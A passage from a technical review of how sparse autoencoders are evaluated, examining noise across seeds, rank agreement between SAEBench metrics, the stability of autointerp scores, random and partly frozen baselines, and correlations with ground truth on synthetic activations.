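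There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The sparse probing and SCR tasks involve categories such as professions and product types, while the unstable features in GPT-2 mostly respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". These features also have little effect on the SAE's output. And when Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from the features that reappeared most often across runs, most of its benchmark scores were close to those of a standard SAE. It scored 0.673 on sparse probing with one latent, compared with 0.656 for the standard SAE, and 0.258 on SCR top-20, compared with 0.269. Both differences are within the reseed noise Chanin measured on his main SAE. Only the autointerp score clearly changed, from 0.818 for the standard SAE to 0.850.

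Researchers could test the explanation on the SAEs Chanin has published. For each sparse probing task, they would compare the latents the classifier uses in a variant's three runs. If seed-dependent features cause the noise, accuracy should vary most between runs on the tasks where the latents don't match.

Such a check would need a strict definition of a match. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired features between SAEs trained on image models with different seeds, then removed each feature and its partner in turn and compared the effects on the model's output. The second removal nearly reproduced the first for between 12% and 70% of pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. Two cosine similarities predicted this with errors on at most 3.4% of pairs, but the cut-off for decoder directions was 0.96. Some features that count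 as shared at the usual cut-off of 0.7 may do noticeably different things.

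## Checking that the ranking survives a change of metric or settings

A ranking that holds across training seeds can still depend on the choice of metric or on the metric's settings. For example, sparse probing can use one latent or ten, and autointerp can take its passages from web pages or from Wikipedia. If such a change puts a different SAE first, the original result held for only one setting. One of Chanin's five requirements is that a metric should rank SAEs the same way under any settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

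### Rank correlation with four SAEs

To calculate the Spearman correlation between two rankings, take the difference d between each SAE's positions in them. With n SAEs and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For four SAEs, Spearman's ρ simplifies to 1 − Σd²/10, where d is the difference between an SAE's two ranks. Suppose sparse probing with one latent gives the order A, B, C, D, and with ten latents it gives C, B, D, A. The ranks differ by 3 for A, 0 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. The squared differences sum to 14, so ρ = −0.4.

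Four SAEs have only 24 possible orders, and ρ can take only eleven values. This is how often each value would occur if the rankings were unrelated:

| ρ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders out of 24 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Two unrelated rankings of four SAEs have a correlation of −0.4 or lower in 9 cases out of 24, or 38%. They agree perfectly in 1 case out of 24. If a perfect reversal would also have counted as a finding, the probability of a result that extreme is 2 in 24, or 8%, so no single correlation can pass the usual 5% test.

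### Agreement between the SAEBench metrics

Chanin calculated ρ for every pair of metrics on each of his two panels, leaving out metrics with an SNR below 1. The average correlation was +0.44 among the 30 metrics left on the cross-architecture panel and +0.08 among the 17 left on the Matryoshka panel. He concludes that SAEBench reliably ranks SAEs only when they are obviously different.

An average over many pairs of metrics is more informative than a single correlation, but an average of +0.08 is still compatible with no agreement. Seventeen unrelated rankings would have an average correlation at least that high about 8% of the time. The real probability is higher because some of the metrics, such as MSE and explained variance, are near-duplicates.

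The average correlation of +0.44 is too high to be chance, but it may reflect the panel's mix of k = 50 and k = 100 more than differences between the SAE designs. If every metric put the two k = 100 SAEs first and otherwise ranked at random, the average correlation would be +0.8. If only 22 of the 30 metrics did this and the other eight ranked all the SAEs at random, it would still be about +0.42. The metrics could therefore correlate this strongly without consistently ranking Matryoshka above or below BatchTopK.

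It's also unclear how much different metrics ought to agree. The SAEBench metrics are meant to measure different qualities, some of which conflict. For example, MSE should rank Matryoshka below BatchTopK, and SCR should rank it above. If all eight metrics gave the same order, seven of them would be redundant. Low agreement between MSE and SCR is a problem only if the goal is to decide which SAE is better overall.

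Two settings of one metric are a different case, because researchers report them under the same name. On the Matryoshka panel, sparse probing with one latent correlated at −0.4 with sparse probing with ten. SCR top-100 correlated at between −0.2 and −0.4 with SCR at top-2, top-10 and top-500. Chanin calls these stark contradictions, which is too strong for values that unrelated rankings produce so often. He also used only one of the three training seeds here. Sparse probing with ten latents, as with one, doesn't rank the variants consistently across seeds (the average correlation is +0.13), so another seed could easily have given a positive correlation between the two settings.

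The two sparse probing settings may not be interchangeable either. An SAE that splits "attorney" into several narrower latents could score badly at k = 1 and well at k = 10, and both scores would be accurate. It would be a mistake to report only one of them as "sparse probing". The case against SCR is stronger, because on artificial data its correlation with true quality changes from positive to negative as top-N increases.

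Chanin could run a better test with the scores he already has by ranking all twelve Matryoshka SAEs under each setting, instead of four from one seed. The correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.58 for four SAEs and 0.30 for twelve. With twelve, a correlation of about ±0.6 would be significant at the 5% level.

### Changing the autointerp pipeline

Autointerp has more settings than any other SAEBench metric. They include the text, the passages to show, the language model that writes the descriptions (the explainer) and the one that tests them (the scorer). In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied several of these settings one at a time to see how much the scores changed.

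They worked with SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and scored roughly 250 latents in most experiments. They used four scoring methods, each of which starts from a written description of the latent:

- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires, and the score is the correlation with its real activations. Zero is chance.
- **Detection:** the scorer decides which passages activate the latent, as in SAEBench. A score of 0.5 is chance.
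- **Fuzzing:** the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Again, 0.5 is chance.
- **Purity:** the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept. The score is high if the latent's strongest activations are on the passages that express it.

They described and scored the same latents on four corpora: The Pile, C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub code. To test whether the choice of passages mattered, they took five random samples of ten passages from the 100 that activated each latent most. They also compared two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and had each description reworded three times. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

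The intraclass correlation (ICC) summarises how well the scores of individual latents hold up:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

If the ICC is 1, each latent gets the same score every time. At 0.5, half of the variance comes from lasting differences between latents and half from rescoring the same latent. Van der Ben and colleagues treat anything below 0.5 as poor. In each cell, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B:

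| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description makes little difference except under fuzzing. This result may slightly understate the effect of rewording, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the new versions. When GPT-4o-mini reworded the descriptions for Pythia-160M, the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46, although the ICC for detection did not fall much.

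A new corpus or a new draw changes the scores of individual latents much more. Some of the corpus effect may be real, since a latent for legal citations should behave differently on code. But van der Ben and colleagues also found unstable scores between The Pile and C4, which are both mostly general web text. Real differences in behavior can't explain the effect of a new draw. One Pythia latent received almost the same description on all five draws, something like "algebraic equations and variable assignments", and a detection score of 0.65 each time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

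### A shift that all latents share

The negative ICCs for random draws look as if rescoring were worse than chance. The average scores on each draw suggest another explanation:

| Average score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia-160M | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Simulation, Apertus-8B | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |
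| Purity, Pythia-160M | 0.554 | 0.623 | 0.485 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| Purity, Apertus-8B | 0.559 | 0.610 | 0.460 | 0.398 | 0.283 |
| Detection, Pythia-160M | 0.611 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| Detection, Apertus-8B | 0.604 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.601 |

The Pythia simulation averages range from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, and the draws come in the same order on both language models. If each latent's passages were an independent random sample, chance differences would mostly cancel out over 239 latents, and the averages would differ by only a few hundredths. Something about each draw must therefore affect all the latents together. The paper doesn't discuss this, but perhaps the code reused one random seed for every latent, so that a draw picked the same positions from each latent's list of 100 passages.

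The shared shift explains the negative signs but not the instability. Removing the shift, using the published averages and standard deviations, still leaves a very poor ICC for simulation, about 0.12 on Pythia-160M and 0.04 on Apertus-8B. But most of a shared shift cancels when a researcher compares two SAEs scored on the same draw. Even for two different language models, simulation averages on the same draw never differ by more than 0.07.

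### Stable averages, unstable latents

Chanin found that autointerp scores varied by only 0.5% of their mean under new evaluation seeds, while van der Ben and colleagues found ICCs near zero. Both results can hold because Chanin measured the average over 1,000 latents, whereas they measured latents one by one.

The noise per latent is about the same in both studies. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 latents in every run, the standard deviation of the average was 0.002 on his main SAE. If errors are independent between latents, the noise on each latent's score is about 0.002 × √1000 ≈ 0.06. SAEBench scores each latent on fourteen passages, so the score moves by a similar amount (1/14 ≈ 0.07) when the judge changes its answer on one of them. In the draw experiment, the noise on a latent's detection score was about 0.05. Each latent there had ten activating and ten other passages, so one changed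 answer moves the score by 1/20 = 0.05.

Detection scores differ little between latents, with a standard deviation of only about 0.05 or 0.06 on any one draw, so an error of one passage is large by comparison. Averaging over 1,000 latents almost removes this error. Testing each latent on more passages would make the individual scores more reliable too.

So a researcher may be able to use autointerp to compare whole SAEs but not to pick out the most interpretable latents. To test the second use, Van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring latents on each draw and compared the overlap between lists with the overlap expected by chance. For detection, the overlap was 2.1 times chance on Pythia-160M and 1.0 times chance on Apertus-8B. With about 240 latents, sharing one of the ten gives 2.5 times chance, so lists from different draws typically had one latent in common or none. Anyone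 who uses these scores to choose latents for steering a model or studying by hand is therefore choosing mostly at random.

### Do pipeline choices outweigh the design?

The main claim of van der Ben and colleagues is that pipeline choices account for more of the variance in scores than the SAE's design does. For this part, they compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs. These are the estimated percentages of variance from each source, again with Pythia-160M first:

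| Scoring method | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

They conclude that researchers who compare two designs on one corpus and one draw can't reliably attribute a difference in scores to the designs. The percentages of variance don't establish this, because the figures for corpus and design seem to measure different things. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation scores are 0.705, 0.674, 0.663 and 0.567 for the four corpora, and 0.756, 0.682 and 0.602 for the three designs. The designs' averages are further apart, yet design accounts for 2% of the variance and corpus for 38%. The corpus figure must therefore include changes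 in individual latents' scores between corpora. The design figure can't include such changes, because a latent in one SAE has no counterpart in another.

A difference between averages can be detected even when it accounts for only a small share of the variance between latents. The largest difference between designs on Pythia-160M is on simulation, where Matryoshka scores 0.154 lower than ReLU. Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, is −0.44. With 250 latents for each design, the standard error of d is about √(2/250) ≈ 0.09, so the difference is about five standard errors from zero and is very unlikely to be due to the choice of latents.

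It is unclear whether Matryoshka is less interpretable, because the scoring methods disagree. ReLU ranks first on simulation and purity, Matryoshka on detection, and BatchTopK on fuzzing. Most of the gaps outside simulation are small enough to be noise, but Matryoshka's lead over ReLU on detection is about two standard errors. All four methods are supposed to measure how well a description fits a latent, so their disagreement is harder to justify than one between MSE and SCR.

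The results on Apertus-8B give a better reason to doubt the ranking. BatchTopK averages 0.700 on detection, compared with 0.619 for Matryoshka and 0.618 for ReLU. The paper calls all the differences on this model small, but these averages and their standard deviations imply an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 0.7, which is conventionally between medium and large. The same BatchTopK SAE, with the same corpus, explainer and scorer, averages only 0.617 in the experiment on explainers. Some unreported difference between the two experiments therefore changed the score by as much as the choice of SAE design appeared to. For example, the experiments may have treated latents with fewer than ten activating passages differently, and excluding those removes about half of the latents on this model.

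Comparisons between papers are subject to all of these effects at once. On Pythia-160M, average detection scores range from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora and from 0.657 to 0.678 across the three designs. If one paper tested BatchTopK on The Pile and another tested Matryoshka on Wikipedia, the difference in corpus could easily produce the whole gap between their scores. SAEBench avoids most of this problem by using the same corpus and pipeline for everyone. But neither SAEBench nor this study, which compared the designs only on The Pile, can show whether its ranking would be the same on a different corpus. Repeating this study's comparison on all four corpora would answer the question for Pythia-160M and take about 15 hours, since the original took 3.7 hours for one corpus.

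### Checks before comparing scores

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, proposes scoring latents without writing descriptions, because description-based scores mix the quality of the explanation process with the interpretability of the latent. This would remove variation due to the explainer and the wording, but scores would still depend on the corpus and the choice of passages, which matter more for every method except fuzzing.

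Van der Ben and colleagues suggest a stability check instead. A researcher repeats the evaluation several times while varying one factor, which by default is the random draw because it takes the fewest resources to vary. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lists of top latents overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. The overlap threshold is lenient, since lists of ten from 250 latents can pass with an average overlap of less than one latent.

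The ICC threshold is useful for choosing individual latents, but it's the wrong test for comparing SAEs. Detection falls below it on random draws, with ICCs of 0.18 and 0.07, even though its averages barely move. To compare two SAEs, a researcher should score both on the same draws and corpora and check whether the difference between their averages keeps the same sign. If the SAEs were equally good and the draws independent, one of them would score higher on all five draws only one time in 16.

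They also ask papers to report five things:

- the corpus, including its size and subject matter
- how many activating passages they used and how they selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The list leaves out the scorer, although the paper cites earlier work in which smaller scorers gave lower scores on detection and fuzzing. It also omits how researchers treated latents with too few activating passages. Both should be on the list, because either could change an SAE's average score even if the SAE stayed the same.

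## Testing the metric on autoencoders of known quality

A metric can separate SAEs consistently, as TPP top-500 does, but still rank them in the wrong order. One way to check the order is to damage a trained SAE and see whether its score drops. Another is to train SAEs on artificial data with a known dictionary and measure how much of the dictionary each SAE finds.

### Shuffled and random autoencoders

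Chanin made two damaged versions of the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. In one, he shuffled the decoder, so each latent fires on the same tokens as before but adds another latent's direction to the reconstruction. In the other, he replaced all the weights with random ones and set the firing threshold to give the same L0 as the original, about 125. These are the means and standard deviations over three evaluation seeds:

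| Metric | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.745 ± 0.003 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
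| TPP top-10 | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |

To save compute, he used fewer datasets for sparse probing and SCR and only 200 latents for autointerp, so some scores differ from those in his reseeding test. He used the same reduced setup for all three SAEs.

Shuffling the decoder doesn't change the scores for sparse probing, sae-probes or autointerp, because these metrics use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. A high score on them is therefore no evidence that the decoder's directions, which researchers rely on to edit a model's activations, are meaningful. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a description can fit a feature well even if the network doesn't use that feature.

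All six scores are lower for the random SAE than for the trained one, but some are still high. Guessing would score 0.5 on sparse probing, and the random SAE's score is about two thirds of the way from there to the trained SAE's. This is plausible because, among 16,000 random directions, a few will correlate with almost any concept. On autointerp, the random SAE's 0.694 is no better than the 0.71 a judge would score by picking nothing, so the descriptions of its latents did not help the judge.

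Chanin counts TPP as passing both tests and says its drop is well outside reseed noise. His numbers don't establish this for top-10, where a t-test comparing the trained SAE with either damaged SAE gives a p-value of about 0.12. More seeds would probably make the difference clear, but a researcher who ran TPP top-10 only once couldn't rely on it to distinguish a trained SAE from random weights.

### How many steps fit between random and trained

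The gap between the random SAE's score and the trained one's is roughly the range a metric has for distinguishing SAEs. Dividing this gap by the smallest reliable difference (3.93 standard deviations) gives the number of distinguishable steps. For sparse probing, the gap is 0.858 − 0.744 = 0.114. The same SAE has a reseed standard deviation of 0.004 in the default setup, so there are 0.114 / (3.93 × 0.004) ≈ 7 steps.

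| Metric | Gap | Reseed standard deviation | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.136 | 0.001 | 35 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.406 | 0.003 | 34 |
| Autointerp | 0.096 | 0.003 | 8 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.114 | 0.004 | 7 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.210 | 0.009 | 6 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.044 | 0.015 | 0.7 |

These counts are rough, because the gaps come from the reduced setup and the standard deviations from the default one. The count for sae-probes could be anywhere from 23 to 29, because Chanin rounds its variation to 0.2% of the mean, which puts the standard deviation between 0.0012 and 0.0015. The trained SAE's score on sae-probes is also puzzling, because it differs from the 0.806 the same SAE scored in the reseeding test, and Chanin doesn't list sae-probes among the metrics whose setup he reduced.

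Seven steps are enough to compare trained SAEs with random ones, but trained SAEs tend to score similarly to each other. A single evaluation with sae-probes can distinguish two designs that differ by a tenth of the gap in score between random and trained SAEs, but a single evaluation with sparse probing can't.

### Autoencoders that are only partly random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion than the audit. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines in which part of the SAE stays random:

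- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** both halves train, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the decoder and the firing thresholds train.

They trained every SAE on 500 million tokens. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

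| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But the 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder and the 0.73 from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. On autointerp, where guessing scores 0.5, the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88 and the trained SAE 0.90, but only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

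The two studies seem to disagree mainly because their baselines differ. Chanin's random SAE learns nothing, whereas each of these baselines has a trained encoder, a trained decoder, or both. The Frozen Decoder has a trained encoder, the only part that sparse probing and autointerp use, so it's not surprising that it does well on sparse probing. The Frozen Encoder is the baseline most like Chanin's random SAE. On sparse probing with five latents, it scores 0.118 below the trained SAE, which is close to the 0.114 gap between Chanin's random and trained SAEs.

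The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a perpendicular component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of its length. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance of a true feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting direction. But a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Even at their strictest limit, 0.95, it can reach 0.31. At that limit, sparse probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681, which may mean that partly learned directions are enough for these metrics.

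Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the baselines, using two designs on three layers of two language models. The trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 of 30 on sparse probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two SAEs are equal.

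Some of the near-ties on RAVEL probably reflect a problem with the metric. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since its cause score would be 0 and its isolation score 1. So edits made with these SAEs appear to have little effect on that layer, and RAVEL's good record in the audit comes entirely from layer 12.

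The experiment does show that sparse probing with one latent is poor at separating better SAEs from worse ones. Freezing every decoder direction at a random value cuts explained variance by a third but lowers the score on this metric by only 0.029. That is less than the 0.035 difference needed to detect a change from a single pair of evaluations on Chanin's main SAE. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each metric. Each baseline takes about 12 hours to train on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

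### Random controls for image models

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran a similar check on SAEs for image models, where people have already labelled the concepts. They used photographs of birds annotated with 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes with labelled objects. They compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations, on five metrics:

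| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MS | Whether images that activate a latent resemble each other | Barely changes between conditions |
| FMS | How well latents predict a labelled attribute | Barely changes on birds, drops on scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether similar inputs have similar latent activations | Higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones |
| MATCHScore | How closely the firing of up to three latents matches each label | Drops for both random conditions |
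| TAPAScore | Whether the matched latents switch on or off when someone edits the attribute in the image | Drops to near zero for both |

CKNNA may have failed because a random linear map roughly preserves the distances between points. An untrained SAE might therefore keep similar inputs together better than a trained one that reorganises them into concepts.

Klotz and colleagues designed the two metrics that passed on both datasets, and they didn't test the SAEBench metrics. Passing this check also proves little, because both metrics easily separate trained SAEs from random ones but rank the trained SAEs differently. On the bird images, the MATCHScore of TopK SAEs kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while their TAPAScore peaked at a small dictionary and then fell sharply.

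Larger dictionaries also raise the MATCHScore of untrained SAEs, because more latents mean more chance matches. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. SAEBench doesn't correct its sparse probing scores this way, even though untrained SAEs score high on that test and the SAEs it compares vary in dictionary size.

### Activations built from a known dictionary

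Damaged SAEs can't show whether a metric puts good SAEs in the right order. For that, Chanin used artificial activations from a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built around a dictionary of 16,384 features, each a random direction in 768 dimensions. The program generates an activation in four steps:

1. Decide which features fire. Each feature i gets a random number from a normal distribution, slightly correlated with the others, and fires if the number exceeds Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i), where p_i is its firing probability. This probability ranges from 0.4 for the most common features to 0.0005 for the rarest.
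2. Draw a strength c_i for each feature that fires, averaging between 4 and 5.
3. Apply a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees with four levels, in which each feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one of the four children can fire at a time.
4. Add up the directions, weighted by strength, plus a constant: x = Σ c_i d_i + b.

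On average, 34 features fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they assume real SAEs also have fewer latents than the language model has features. Chanin assumes these SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most common features.

Two ground-truth scores compare an SAE with the true dictionary. GT-MCC pairs latents with features one-to-one by the Hungarian method and averages the similarities of the pairs:

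GT-MCC = (1 / 4,096) × Σ |w_j · d_i|

Here w_j is the latent's decoder direction and d_i is the direction of its feature, both of length 1. Random directions would score about 0.15 instead of 0, because with so many features, one is usually nearby. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features would score 0.71.

GT-F1 measures how well each latent fires when its feature does. Suppose a feature fires on 100 activations, and its latent fires on 150, including 90 of those 100. The latent's precision is 90/150 = 0.6 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.9. Its F1 score combines the two as 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72. GT-F1 is the average F1 score over all latents.

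GT-MCC uses only an SAE's decoder, whereas sparse probing uses only the encoder. GT-MCC compares the decoder's directions as a set, so shuffling them wouldn't change the score. An SAE could therefore score perfectly on GT-MCC even if its encoder fired at random. Sparse probing can correlate with GT-MCC only because training tends to improve the encoder and decoder together.

### Which design is best on known features?

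Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs of five designs, including Matching Pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC and GT-F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but scored poorly on both. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved but its GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell, so it was using the overlap between directions to reconstruct the input instead of finding the features.

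This is good evidence that reconstruction can rank designs wrongly. But Korznikov and colleagues trained four designs on the same artificial data with different settings and found nearly the reverse for Matryoshka. With 20 active latents, average similarity to the true features was 0.644 for TopK, 0.441 for JumpReLU, 0.322 for BatchTopK and 0.309 for Matryoshka. Explained variance ranked the four designs in the same order. So knowing the true features doesn't settle which design is best, because training settings matter too. Whether reconstruction is a good guide may depend on which designs are compared.

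Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their data is realistic partly because it reproduces patterns from real SAEs, such as Matryoshka's strong SAEBench results. Using the same data to judge SAEBench is somewhat circular. Matryoshka's lead on SAEBench includes a lead on SCR, a metric the audit rejects. If SCR is invalid, reproducing that lead is weaker evidence that the data is realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that no one knows how many features a real language model has or how strongly those features correlate.

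### Correlations with true quality

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering the five designs at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. He built artificial versions of the benchmark tasks:

- **Sparse probing:** 92 tasks that ask whether a feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", is firing. The combinations imitate concepts that a model might split in two, such as capital and lowercase L.
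- **TPP:** 60 groups of four sibling features, which take the place of professions.
- **SCR:** 9 to 12 pairs of features from different trees, one as the target and one as the unwanted signal.

He expected no correlation on tasks that use features outside the most common 4,096, because the SAEs shouldn't have latents for those features. The table shows Spearman correlations over the 35 SAEs, averaged over three sets of tasks. The three numbers in each cell are for k = 1, 4 and 16 in sparse probing, and for top-10, top-100 and top-500 in TPP and SCR.

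| Tasks | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 / +0.76 / +0.49 | +0.31 / +0.46 / −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | +0.48 / +0.68 / +0.87 | +0.47 / +0.37 / +0.51 |
| Sparse probing, single features outside the SAE | +0.01 / +0.23 / +0.19 | −0.35 / −0.58 / −0.37 |
| TPP | −0.03 / +0.46 / +0.60 | −0.69 / −0.57 / −0.49 |
| TPP, features outside the SAE | +0.42 / +0.75 / +0.71 | −0.03 / +0.36 / +0.25 |
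| SCR | +0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 | +0.41 / −0.34 / −0.42 |

With 35 independent SAEs, a correlation beyond about ±0.33 would be significant at the 5% level. These SAEs aren't fully independent, because each design accounts for seven of them, so the real threshold is higher.

Chanin accepts a metric if it tracks either ground-truth score. That test is too easy to pass. As L0 rises, GT-MCC rises or stays level for most designs, while GT-F1 falls for every design except Matryoshka, so a metric that responded only to L0 would probably correlate with one score or the other. TPP at top-100 and top-500 fits this pattern, correlating positively with GT-MCC and negatively with GT-F1. Sparse probing on combinations and SCR top-10 are more convincing because they correlate positively with both.

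A better test would hold L0 fixed. Each of the seven L0 values has five SAEs, one per design, so Chanin could calculate the correlation between the metric and quality within each group and average the seven results. If a metric were unrelated to quality, this average would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so these SAEs are enough to detect a strong relationship.

### Saturation in sparse probing

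Sparse probing does best overall, but on easy tasks it stops distinguishing between SAEs. When probing for single features with 16 latents (k = 16), almost every trained SAE scores above 0.99, although their GT-MCC values range from 0.56 to 0.79. This probably explains why the correlation on single features is lower at k = 16 (+0.49) than at k = 4 (+0.76). On combinations of features, which are harder, the correlation keeps rising as k increases, reaching +0.87.

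Saturation matters less for SAEBench. Its tasks use at most five latents in the usual settings, and the trained Gemma SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.87, well below the ceiling. Its labels are also noisier than those in artificial data, where the right answer is always known. For SAEBench, the correlations of +0.48 to +0.70 at k = 1 are probably a better guide than the correlation of +0.87.

Chanin recommends sae-probes most strongly but didn't test it separately on artificial data, so its validity hasn't been tested directly. Its method is similar enough to sparse probing that the sparse probing result probably applies to it too.

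### TPP

At top-10, TPP has no correlation with GT-MCC and a strong negative correlation with GT-F1, so SAEs whose latents fire less accurately tend to score higher. At large N, TPP has a decent correlation with GT-MCC, but TPP scores fall during training.

TPP also correlates better with GT-MCC on features outside the SAE than on features inside it. Chanin suggests that TPP detects some kind of mixing between the two groups. This makes the score hard to interpret, but it would still be useful if it ranked SAEs correctly on missing concepts, because researchers who use real language models don't know which concepts an SAE has latents for.

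He repeated the analysis on three altered versions of the artificial data, and TPP seems to do much better on them. On features inside the SAE, its top-10 correlations with GT-MCC are +0.75, +0.65 and +0.77, compared with +0.18 for the same calculation on the original data. But each altered version has only nine SAEs: five trained, three damaged and one built to be perfect. A metric that ranked the damaged SAEs lowest, the perfect one highest and the trained ones at random would still have an average correlation of about +0.6. These results give little reason to trust TPP's ranking of trained SAEs.

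### SCR

Chanin also recommends avoiding SCR, but the evidence against its validity is weaker. Top-10 SCR has a correlation of +0.65 with GT-MCC, about the same as sparse probing with one latent, and it drops to zero for both damaged SAEs. He rejects it because of other failures, including its decline during training on BatchTopK SAEs.

One of these failures is that the correlation changes sign as top-N increases. It is −0.31 at top-50, −0.15 at top-100 and −0.64 at top-500. Even if the 35 SAEs were independent, only the last would be significant. Switching off 500 latents is also far more drastic here than on a real SAE, because it removes 12% of a dictionary of 4,096 but only 1.5% of one with 32,768. Top-500 on the larger SAE is proportionally equivalent to about top-60 here. SCR is therefore clearly invalid at top-500, and there is no evidence in its favour at the intermediate settings.

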